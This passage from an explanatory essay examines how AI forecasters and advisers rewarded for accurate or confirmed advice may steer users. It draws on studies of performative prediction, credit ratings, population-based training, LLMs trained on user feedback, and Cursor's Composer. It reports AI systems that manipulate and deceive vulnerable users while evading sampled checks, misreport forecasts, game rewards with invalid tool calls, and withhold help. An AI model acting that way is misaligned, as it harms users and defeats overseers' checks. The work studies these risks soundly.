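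The conclusion that errors above 5–10% are common applies only to this toy setting, because the strength of the influence was randomly generated rather than measured from how people respond to forecasts. The more useful result is that the error correlated more strongly with how far the self-consistent forecast lay from an even split between the outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

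### Adding an audit

If no scoring rule is enough by itself, a natural next step is to punish misreporting separately. For instance, a regulator can demand a bank's internal documents and find out whether its published forecast matched what its analysts believed. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such audits to a model of a single yes-or-no forecast.

In one version, the real chance moves part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. In another, extreme forecasts push the real chance back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. The expected cost of an audit rises with the gap between the forecast and the original chance. Chan proves that in both versions, no strictly proper scoring rule makes it best to report the original chance, however large the fine, unless that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

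A small exaggeration raises the adviser's expected score by more than the expected fine. Suppose a student's chance is 70% and moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast. Without audits, the best forecast under the quadratic score is about 76.7%. Now suppose audits impose an expected fine equal to the squared gap between the forecast and 70%. Exaggerating by one percentage point gains about 0.0007 on Chan's version of the score and adds only 0.0001 to the expected fine, so the best forecast is still too high, at 72.5%. A fine four times as large lowers it to 70.9%. For small gaps, the gain grows roughly in proportion to the gap while the fine grows with its square, so a larger fine shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it.

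Paying the forecaster a flat amount, whatever the outcome, does work if the audit is kept. The forecaster can then affect only the fine, and minimises it by reporting the original chance. Many human experts already work this way, earning a salary and risking trouble if somebody catches them lying.

Chan acknowledges the weaknesses. It is unclear how to fine an algorithm, although a penalty during training might serve the same purpose. The audit assumes that somebody can tell how far the forecast was from the original chance, and anybody who knew that would hardly need the forecaster. Flat pay also gives the forecaster no reason to find out what the chance is. The standard of honesty is a further problem. When extreme forecasts push the chance towards 50%, a forecast of 70% that is honest in Chan's sense leads to a real chance of 66.8%, so the auditor would be enforcing a forecast that is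 wrong once people have heard it. If the auditor instead compared the forecast with the chance after publication, the newspaper could print 90% for its bank and pass every audit.

### Retraining finds an honest forecast, but not a good one

The adviser has an incentive to exaggerate because it considers how its forecast will affect the outcome when choosing it. If the designers instead treat the outcomes as given and fit the next forecast to them, the incentive disappears. This is the repeated retraining that led to the stable forecast in the strong student example. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with a strictly proper score, a forecast is stable under this retraining exactly when it is self-consistent.

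The bank's chance of failure then depends on the first forecast. If that forecast is 50%, the real chance is 47.6%. Printing 47.6% lowers the chance to 44.6%, and further rounds bring the forecast down to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the next ones are 71.8% and 73.8%, and they climb to 90%. The 60% forecast is a tipping point, and retraining moves forecasts away from it on either side. Two newspapers that began with forecasts of 59% and 61% would both end up printing accurate forecasts, but the bank would probably be safe in the first case and ruined in the second.

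Oesterheld and colleagues still think this is safer than maximising the score. The reader gets a true probability, and the procedure doesn't search for the most predictable world. Designers can also limit the system to questions that have only one self-consistent forecast, provided that forecast is acceptable. But if a question has several self-consistent forecasts, the procedure doesn't look for the better one.

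Whether training behaves in this way depends on how the procedure adjusts the forecast. Suppose the forecast is a number, and after each outcome the procedure calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different and the outcome the same. Following those calculations leads towards self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead tries different forecasts and reinforces the ones that scored well. Those scores include the effect of each forecast on the outcome, so training leads towards the highest-scoring forecast, which in the bank example is that a run is certain.

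A college that trains an adviser on match rewards would usually be in this second situation. The advice is text and the reward is a number that arrives after the exam, so the natural way to train the adviser is to reinforce whatever advice earned the reward.

The incentive can also return through the choice of training method. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if designers use the accumulated score to choose among methods, they will tend to pick one that exploits influence. For example, a college that trained several versions of its adviser in the safe way, ran them for a year and kept the one with the best record would be selecting for influence.

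The same distinction applies to regret, the gap between the score a forecaster earned and the score the best available rival would have earned. If the rival is scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's announcements produced, average regret goes to zero exactly when average error does, though the forecaster may still swing between several self-consistent forecasts. If the rival is instead scored on the outcomes its own announcements would have produced, only a forecaster that finds the influence that earns the highest score has no regret.

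### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies faced this problem long before AI advisers existed. A low rating raises a firm's borrowing costs, which makes it more likely to default. Some loan contracts also contain rating triggers, clauses that automatically change the terms when the rating falls. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported exposure to such triggers.

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011 working paper; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, 2013) models a rating agency that wants only to be accurate. The rated firm's cash flow varies at random, its interest payments depend on its rating, and its owners default when keeping it going is no longer worthwhile. The model can have several equilibria, in each of which the ratings correctly state the chance of default and the owners respond to them as well as they can. A soft agency's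 high ratings keep interest low, so the owners keep the firm going for longer. A tough agency is equally accurate, but its low ratings raise interest, so the owners default sooner.

In a worked example where bankruptcy destroys 20% of the firm's assets, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the asset value under the tough agency and almost nothing under the soft one. The example depends on cash flow tending to return to a long-term average. If cash flow instead follows the random process that finance textbooks usually assume, there is only one equilibrium.

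The agencies found this circularity awkward. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why it generally ignored triggers: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Moody's ran stress tests to check whether a firm would survive if its triggers went off. Manso objects that a firm can fail the test and still be safe under a higher rating that is equally accurate. Failing the test shows that a forecast of collapse would come true if the agency published it, but that doesn't justify publishing it.

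Manso proposes that the firm pay the agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. If the fee is tiny compared with the value of the agency's reputation for accuracy, the agency still puts accuracy first, but chooses soft ratings when both soft and tough ratings would be accurate. Critics have long objected that fees from the firms lead to flattering ratings, and Manso accepts that this concern is valid. In the terms used here, the fee adds a small value reward to a match reward to break a tie. The result also depends on bankruptcy being the only cost. If owners could respond to tough ratings by investing better, tough ratings might be worth having.

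The agency in this model has no preference among accurate ratings. An agency with a quadratic score would prefer those that make the firm more predictable, because they would raise its score. In some of Manso's tough equilibria, the firm defaults immediately, which is a fully predictable outcome.

### What the argument assumes

Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the adviser knows how people will respond, while whoever designs the reward does not. Real advisers know this only roughly, but they still have an incentive to influence people, because the expected score depends only on the average response. Suppose a confident forecast encourages half the students and makes the other half complacent to the same degree. An adviser that can't tell the two groups apart gains nothing from its influence. If it can identify them from their messages, it scores higher by exaggerating to the first group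 and hedging with the second. Knowing the user better therefore increases the gain from influencing her, as well as the accuracy of the advice.

The argument also assumes that the adviser maximises its expected score. A system trained only on past records, whose outcomes its own forecasts did not affect, may never learn to take its influence into account. If it still understands how people react to forecasts, it may end up looking for a self-consistent forecast, one that matches what it expects to happen once people have reacted to it. The mathematics shows which behaviour scores highest, but only experiments can show whether a particular system has learned it.

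The model understates the problem in one respect, because its adviser can affect the outcome only by announcing a number. The newspaper, for example, has to misreport to frighten depositors. A study adviser that can also send reminders or rearrange a timetable could make a student's result more predictable and then truthfully report the chance of a pass.

The model has a single forecaster, but Oesterheld and colleagues also analyse a simple prediction market, whose published forecast is the average of many traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. A trader with 1% of the capital has very little influence on the outcome, so she does best by being accurate. If all the traders are small, the market's forecast is close to self-consistent, though it may still be the 90% forecast that ruins the bank. One large trader is enough to spoil this result, and the market's forecast can then be worse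 than the small traders' forecasts.

Personal advice is usually closer to the case of the large trader. A college's AI adviser may be one of many on the market, but its forecast is the only one influencing a student who consults no one else.

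## Whether trained systems learn to steer

Four things have to be true before training turns the incentive to steer into behaviour, and each is open to an objection.

- The adviser must affect the outcome that decides its reward. Many systems have no such effect during training, because developers train them on old records, in which every outcome happened before the system produced anything.
- The training procedure must give advice credit for its effects. Some procedures treat each outcome as given and only adjust the forecast to fit it better.
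- The system must be able to discover how to steer. Predicting students better may be easier than changing them, and an adviser that never happens to send a reminder can't learn that reminders raise the pass rate.
- The behaviour must last once training is over. Developers often freeze a system's parameters before releasing it. From then on it earns no reward, so it seems to have nothing to gain by steering.

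*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) names these stages. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a system has an incentive to fit its answers to the test on which researchers will judge it, and researchers hide that incentive by keeping the test out of the training data.

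Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. If some kinds of user are easier to predict, the recommender has an incentive to drive the others away. A recommender that gets no data on how its choices change its audience won't learn to act on this incentive, so the incentive stays hidden. Even if something reveals it, the recommender may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away could be too hard or because improving its predictions raises its score more.

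This makes it hard to interpret an experiment in which the system doesn't steer. The system may have had no way to learn steering, or it may have been too small, trained too briefly, or unlucky.

### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

To get round this, Krueger and colleagues built two environments so simple that a system would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and training minimises its squared error. The best prediction for both is zero. But whenever the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The system can therefore accept about 0.25 of extra squared error now to make the next round easier.

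The other environment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here the system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and adds a full point to the next. The researchers train the system to maximise only the current round's reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect every time. A system that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it gives up reward now to gain more in later rounds, which its training was meant to ignore. An adviser would be doing something similar if it accepted a few wrong forecasts this term to get more predictable students next term.

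Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The scoring formula and each copy's learning rule stayed the same, but systems now often failed. The researchers tried the game with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and systems failed only when the population was large and selection was frequent. A larger population is more likely to contain a copy that happens to cooperate a lot, and selection then multiplies it.

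The researchers also found failures without selection between copies when they tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action brings from past experience. A system that has been cooperating will usually have cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperating tends to look rewarding. In 10 of 30 runs, the system learned to cooperate most of the time. This happened only when the researchers gave it an artificial memory of defecting for a poor reward and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without that contrived start, it always learned to defect.

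As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues used a method they call context swapping, which rotates the systems through separate copies of the environment so that each system's investment benefits the next one to arrive. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 systems and selection after every round, the systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

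The third experiment simulated the news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the user clicked on something. Seeing a topic at the top always increased that user type's interest in it, and user types that liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 recommenders at a time, both with and without selecting for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated this 20 times.

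Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Recommenders under selection changed their users more than the others did when their accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Context swapping didn't help here, perhaps because the copies of the environment had grown too different for the same behaviour to suit them all.

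Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real readers change this way. Their results also held only when the user types started roughly equal in number and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The experiments do show that a developer can reveal an incentive without changing the reward, as a college would by keeping only the best-scoring version of its adviser.

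### Old records and live outcomes

Whether the incentive to steer exists depends on where the outcomes come from. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows this with diagrams in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second.

When an adviser is trained on the records of past students, its forecasts cannot affect their grades. Each student's circumstances affect both her grade and what the adviser can see of those circumstances. The adviser bases its forecast on what it sees, and its reward depends on how well the forecast matches the grade. It can therefore raise its reward only by forecasting better.

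If the adviser instead forecasts for current students and is rewarded after their exams, the diagram gains an arrow from the forecast to the grade, which gives the forecast a second path to the reward, through the student. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a share-price predictor that is scored after people have traded on its predictions. Its forecast of a company's collapse causes the collapse, much as the newspaper's forecast ruined the bank, and the predictor earns full reward.

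They expect a system trained on independent records to keep answering as if its answers had no effect, even once people act on them. By the same reasoning, a system trained on live outcomes and then frozen will keep acting as if it were still maximising its training reward. A frozen adviser can therefore steer people even when it has nothing to gain. If evening reminders earned reward during training, it will keep sending them.

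In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reach a similar view by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody changed a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a frozen policy usually isn't an agent, while the process that trained it is. If students came to resent the reminders, the frozen adviser would go on sending them until somebody retrained it.

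Kenton and colleagues also show how a system can learn to influence people from data that seems safe. Earlier work had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, and had concluded that the recommender would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. But developers often fit such models to past clicks, which already reflect how people responded to what a recommender showed them. If people responded differently, the model would predict different clicks and the recommender would learn different behaviour, so its influence is goal-directed by the definition above.

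A college that replaced real grades with predicted ones would need to check the same thing. If the prediction model had been trained on data from students whom earlier advisers had repeatedly reminded, it would predict more passes for students who get reminders, and the new adviser would learn to send them.

### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Researchers have disagreed about whether a plain predictor would learn to influence events. In 2019 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine that answers questions about the future and might make its answers come true.

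John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that an ordinary predictor would not seek out self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He argued that current learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, so the predictor's model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic but would give it no special status.

He contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks that a company's shares are overvalued and still will be in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, which would make the forecast wrong. So the analyst drops it and looks for a self-consistent forecast to publish instead. Somebody would have to add that search to a predictor as an extra step. The machine also couldn't include its own answer among its evidence, because it is still working the answer out.

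Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that training favours simple models. He argued that if the data contain so much about the predictor that it has to model itself, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its model of the world. Using the same machinery for both is simpler, so training should favour a predictor that does this, and it would identify itself with the predictor it is modelling. John_Maxwell compared this to expecting a file-compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself", and the two did not settle the point.

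Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought he and John_Maxwell disagreed because they were imagining different set-ups. John_Maxwell was imagining a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, which predictions can't change. Finnveden was imagining a machine that predicts the future and learns from what then happens. He argued that enough training in the second set-up would select models that find self-consistent forecasts, because their predictions come true. John_Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he meant. Finnveden answered that developers might not notice the difference. They could believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning when their machine had started to alter the data used to score it.

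Demski added that a predictor could drift into self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. For example, someone might often ask the machine what he is going to do, and then often do what it says. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and its next predictions make him more regular still. The predictions end up self-fulfilling, as they would with a deliberate search, though neither the man nor the machine is aiming for this.

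Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave a simple model of such drift. There are two possible outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes its predictions have no effect. It estimates only how often each outcome occurs and picks each prediction at random with those probabilities. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it then predicts B slightly more often. This repeats until it always predicts B.

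If A stands for passing and B for failing, the adviser ends up forecasting that every student will fail, and it is right about all of them. This happens because the adviser repeatedly learns from outcomes that its forecasts have affected. It needs no incentive, and it isn't steering. Freezing the model, or training it only on outcomes from before it was in use, would stop the drift. Rewarding the adviser when its forecast matches the outcome would not, since a forecast of B always earns the reward.

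### Four ways influence could get in

Developers who know this can avoid training a predictor on the effects of its own predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways the predictor might still learn to exploit those effects.

- **Internal search.** A model may consider several forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, either because programmers designed it to or because it learned to during training. If it understands how people react, that choice takes its influence into account, much like the analyst's check before publishing.
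- **Selection outside gradient descent.** Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks, by repeatedly nudging the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Population-based training adds another kind of selection, and so does economic competition. If colleges buy whichever adviser has the best record, they favour advisers that produce their own successes.
- **Generalisation.** A model may learn only from past data and then behave in an unexpected way when people start to act on its answers.
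- **Other training methods.** Developers may one day build powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

Selection has the best experimental support, since Krueger and colleagues tested it. Generalisation is harder to judge. On old records, a model that forecasts what would happen anyway gets exactly the same score as one that looks for whatever answer will turn out to match, so developers would see the difference only in use. Everitt and colleagues expect the first behaviour, but Hudson points out that nothing in the training guarantees it. The data may also contain hints. John_Maxwell accepted that a machine trained on a record of its past predictions and their outcomes might learn to make its predictions more self-fulfilling.

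None of these routes is necessary when a college rewards advice according to the grades that follow, because the reward already includes the effect of the advice.

Hudson's experiments study a predictor that does learn from its influence. A simulated decision-maker chooses among eight actions, each of which leads to one of eight outcomes with probabilities that depend on the context. A neural network forecasts the outcome of every action, and the decision-maker uses the forecasts to favour the actions that look best for itself. The network's score depends only on how well it predicted the outcome of the chosen action. Hudson let the training calculation run through the decision, so the network could improve its score by changing which action the decision-maker took.

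The network became very accurate about whichever action was chosen. Its forecasts for all eight actions taken together improved at first and then became sharply worse, at which point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains this as a self-reinforcing process. The worse the network's forecast for an action, the more reward it gets for keeping that action from being chosen, and a better forecast would be penalised if it made the action more likely to be chosen. Networks that Hudson trained without this incentive went on improving the decision-maker's results. In a network that had already learned to steer, blocking the part of the calculation that ran through the decision reduced the steering.

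Hudson's forecaster misleads the person it advises and scores better for it, which is the feared effect of a match reward. But Hudson built the influence directly into the training because that was the simplest way to produce steering in a toy environment. The result shows the harm that steering does to the decision-maker, and leaves open whether a forecaster would learn to steer in an ordinary training run.

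### Language models and live users

Language models can learn something similar when they are rewarded for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on thumbs-up-style feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

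The researchers also tried to fix the problem with further safety training and by using another language model to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

None of these experiments rewarded a language model for giving advice that comes true. Krueger and colleagues' recommenders and Hudson's predictors were rewarded when their outputs matched what happened, but they were toy models interacting with simulated people. Williams and colleagues trained real language models, and so did Liang and colleagues for their shopping and course advisers, but both based the reward on the user's opinion, which can be favorable whether or not a forecast comes true.

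The case that a college's adviser would learn to steer therefore depends on combining these results. Parts of it are fairly secure. If the reward arrives after the exam, the adviser affects it, and reinforcement learning credits the advice with whatever followed. Language models have also found manipulative tactics by trial and error when those tactics were rewarded. The weakest step is whether the adviser would discover such tactics from exam results. A thumbs-up arrives within the conversation, but a grade arrives months later and depends on much besides the advice, so training would need a great many students to pick out a tactic that raises the pass rate by a percentage point or two. An adviser that can send reminders or change a timetable has stronger tactics to find than one that can only talk.

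## Preferring advice that is easy to confirm

An adviser that can only talk can still easily raise its match reward by recommending whichever course a student is most likely to pass, without changing her chance of passing any course. Training should produce this tactic before it produces a way to change anybody's results, because the chance of passing often differs widely between courses, and these differences show up in the first batch of grades.

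Suppose a student is choosing between two courses. Course A covers material she mostly knows, so she has a 95% chance of passing, but a pass is worth only 2 to her. Course B would teach her something new. She has a 50% chance of passing it, and a pass is worth 10. Failing either course is worth nothing.

| Course | Chance of a pass | Worth of a pass | Expected match reward | Expected value reward |
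|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| B | 50% | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

An adviser that earns 1 for every pass does best by recommending A, while one that earns the value of the outcome does best by recommending B. The student who follows the first adviser loses 3.1 on average. That adviser tells her nothing false, since she is very likely to pass A.

The first adviser would recommend A even if passing B were worth 1,000. Under the value reward, A is the better choice only if her chance of passing B is below 19%. The two rewards therefore lead to different advice whenever that chance is between 19% and 95%.

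The easiest course to confirm depends on the kind of match reward. If the college scores the accuracy of the adviser's forecast with the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.905 for course A and 0.5 for course B. But a course far too advanced for the student, which she would pass only 2% of the time, earns 0.961, because her failing it is more predictable than her passing course A. If the college rewards compliance instead, the easiest advice to confirm is to take whatever course she already meant to take.

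### Misreporting the better option

The student could protect herself by asking for a conditional forecast for each course and choosing for herself. Suppose she always picks the course with the higher forecast chance of a pass, and the college then scores the forecast for that course. It can't score the other forecast, because nobody sees how she would have done in the other course.

In 2010 two computer scientists, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, showed that this arrangement rewards manipulation. Hudson restates their example with the logarithmic score, which is never above zero, so scores closer to zero are better. In terms of courses, the student has a 50% chance of passing statistics and a 25% chance of passing logic.

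| Forecast for statistics | Forecast for logic | Course she takes | Her real chance of a pass | Adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | Statistics | 50% | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (honest) | Logic | 25% | −0.56 |

If the adviser is honest, its expected log score is 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5, which is −0.69. If it understates the student's chance of passing statistics, she takes logic and its expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, which is −0.56. The adviser gains because her result in logic is easier to predict than her result in statistics, but her chance of passing falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The misleading report also has the higher expected quadratic score, 0.625 compared with 0.5 for the honest one.

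This goes further than recommending the safe course, because the adviser changes what she does by telling her something untrue. The college would have trouble catching it. She never takes the course that the false forecast is about, so the college has no grade to check it against, and the forecast that the college does score is honest. If the adviser treated many such students the same way, its record would look perfectly calibrated.

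Hudson gives a medical example. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An adviser scored on accuracy does best by forecasting a 90% chance of death without extra care and a higher chance with it. The hospital then sees no point in the extra care, so about 90 in every 100 of these patients die instead of 20, and the adviser's forecast for patients without extra care is accurate.

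Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score can solve the problem. A symmetric score treats the outcomes alike, so a forecast of an 80% chance of passing earns as much when the student passes as a forecast of an 80% chance of failing earns when she fails. If the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no such score can both make honesty about all the options a best policy and ensure that any misreport about the chosen option lowers the adviser's expected score.

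When there are only two outcomes, any symmetric and strictly proper score, such as the quadratic score, gives an honest forecast its lowest expected score when both outcomes are equally likely. So if the best option has close to a 50% chance of success and another option will probably fail, the adviser scores better by recommending the one that will probably fail. An asymmetric score that rises steadily with the chance of success would remove this incentive, but somebody would first have to decide which outcomes are good, and Hudson notes that this is hard to do for AI systems.

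The result also depends on some conditions about the people involved.

- The student's choice follows the forecasts without exception. If she sometimes chose at random, any forecast might be put to the test, but she would have to be willing to take a bad course now and then.
- She has a single adviser. Hudson's own remedy has several advisers compete on accuracy.
- The outcome is visible only for the option she takes. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a case where this fails. A mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and she asks a forecaster about the chance of rain. It rains or stays dry whichever she picks, so she can check the forecast either way, and an ordinary proper scoring rule keeps a disinterested forecaster honest.
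- The adviser has no stake in the decision apart from its score. Boutilier's forecaster may be related to the owner of the banquet hall and want the mayor to expect rain, which is a familiar reason to distrust advice. Othman and Sandholm's adviser has no such interest, and manipulates the decision only because one result is easier to forecast.

### Vague advice, easy tests and silence

An adviser can make its advice easier to confirm without choosing a safer course or lying about a better one. For the student choosing her courses, it could do so in any of these ways:

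- It gives vague advice. "Take something quantitative" comes true if she passes any of a dozen courses, and it gives her almost no help in choosing between them.
- It sets a low test, or picks the test itself. "You'll keep up with the first few weeks" is easier to confirm than "you'll be ready for the advanced course next year". If the college scores whatever the adviser promised, the adviser has a reason to promise little.
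- It prefers results that arrive soon. A course that ends in a pass this term counts before the college next updates the adviser, whereas the benefits of a difficult foundation course may never reach the adviser's score.
- It stays silent when the outcome is doubtful, for instance by telling her to ask a human tutor.
- It concentrates on students who were likely to pass anyway.

Whether an adviser gains by declining to advise some students depends on how the college scores it. Suppose 60 students each have a 90% chance of passing the course it would recommend, and another 40 each have a 40% chance. If it advises all of them, it can expect 54 + 16 = 70 passes out of 100. If it sends the 40 weaker students elsewhere, it can expect 54 passes out of 60. An adviser that earns a point for each pass would lose 16 points by doing this, but an adviser judged on its success rate would improve from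 70% to 90%. Penalizing failures has a similar effect, as does any rule that leaves certain cases out of the record.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, already uses this kind of reward to train a model called Tab. Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction as a suggestion, which she can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing nothing whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

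The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore. That looks like a real improvement. Jain points out that sometimes nobody could know what the programmer will do next, and a wrong guess interrupts her work. When the model suggests nothing, she loses little because she just keeps typing.

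The same formula would do more harm to study advice. Suppose a college wanted its adviser to recommend only courses that students have at least a 60% chance of passing, and so set the reward at 0.4 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail. Recommending course A would earn 0.35 on average, and recommending course B would lose 0.1. The adviser would never mention course B, although it is the better choice for the student, because the reward doesn't depend on how much passing each course is worth.

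GitHub originally optimised its Copilot tool for the highest acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to *The road to better completions*. It now also measures how many of the suggested characters users accept and keep, and says its newer model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Jain's actual reward also takes the size of a suggestion into account. Both approaches bring the measure closer to usefulness, though longer code isn't always better.

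Cursor had more trouble with Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training it on the reactions of real users and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it never lost reward for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor does want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward stopped the habit from growing. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

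Composer also learned to avoid being penalized for failures by sending invalid instructions to its tools, such as the one that reads files. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained these instructions, and Composer began to send them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid instructions as failures.

Composer's reward isn't a pure match reward, and Jackson and colleagues give little detail about how they identified the cause of the behaviour. Still, these accounts come from the developers of a product that people use, and both habits are what one would expect from the reward formula. Jackson and colleagues add that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who want to finish their work, than in a simulation, and that each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible for code, because a programmer who asks for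 an edit and gets a question notices at once. But a student who takes course A and passes has no reason to complain, so the college wouldn't learn of the problem that way.

### Surgeons and job-training centres

Human professionals have faced similar incentives, and the best evidence concerns whom they choose to help. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish "report cards" showing death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and, later, each surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In a 1996 survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

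*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied elderly Americans who had a heart attack or a bypass between 1987 and 1994. It compared the change in patients' illness in the two states with the change elsewhere, measuring illness by each patient's hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. Illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by between 3.74% and 5.30% relative to other states. It did not fall among heart attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, so the fall among bypass patients probably came from the selection of patients for surgery.

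The sicker heart attack patients then did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker. The sicker patients' death rate rose by 0.82 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but the change was not statistically significant in the other. On the other hand, severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a sign of better care. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

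Dranove and colleagues object that earlier studies of New York, which had found large improvements in care, looked only at people who had the operation. If surgeons turn down the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on can fall while more people die overall. An adviser's success rate has the same weakness if it leaves out the students the adviser declined to help.

Adjusting for difficulty helps up to a point. A college could reward its adviser for the difference between a student's result and the pass rate expected of similar students on that course. The adviser would expect to earn nothing extra by sending the student in the example to course A, because the college already expects 95% of similar students to pass. But Dranove and colleagues argue that doctors know things about their patients that no database contains, and can still pick the ones who will do better than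 the adjustment predicts. An AI adviser that reads a student's messages may know that she has been ill or has just lost her job, and could select students in the same way.

A milder example comes from the Job Training Partnership Act, a US programme for disadvantaged workers. Local centres could earn a bonus of as much as 20 to 30% of their budget if enough trainees found work at good enough wages, which states measured when training ended or a few months later. Critics accused the centres of "cream skimming", which *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) defines as selecting people who help to meet short-run goals instead of those expected to benefit most in the long run.

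In *The Effect of Creaming on Placement Rates*, Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond (1993) used data from Tennessee to estimate that the share of trainees who found jobs would have fallen from 71% to about 62% if the centres had taken a random sample of eligible people. They regarded this as real selection, though less than some critics had claimed. The difference may still overstate the centres' own selection because, as Heckman and colleagues point out, a comparison with everybody eligible mixes the staff's choices with people's own decisions about whether to apply.

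Another study found that caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the opposite of cream skimming and favoured applicants with low expected earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest despite the incentives. Heckman and colleagues warn against generalising from one centre out of more than 600. The bonus also went into the centre's budget rather than to its staff. An AI system that learns only from the reward has no separate wish to help the neediest, so its developers would have to train one in.

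Heckman and colleagues also found that choosing people who would do well anyway did little to reduce the programme's total effect. Their estimates suggest that the gains from training were fairly similar across much of the range of likely earnings. In the example with the two courses, recommending the easy course, A, does harm because a pass in B is worth five times as much. If the easy options are worth about as much as the hard ones, a match reward does much less harm.

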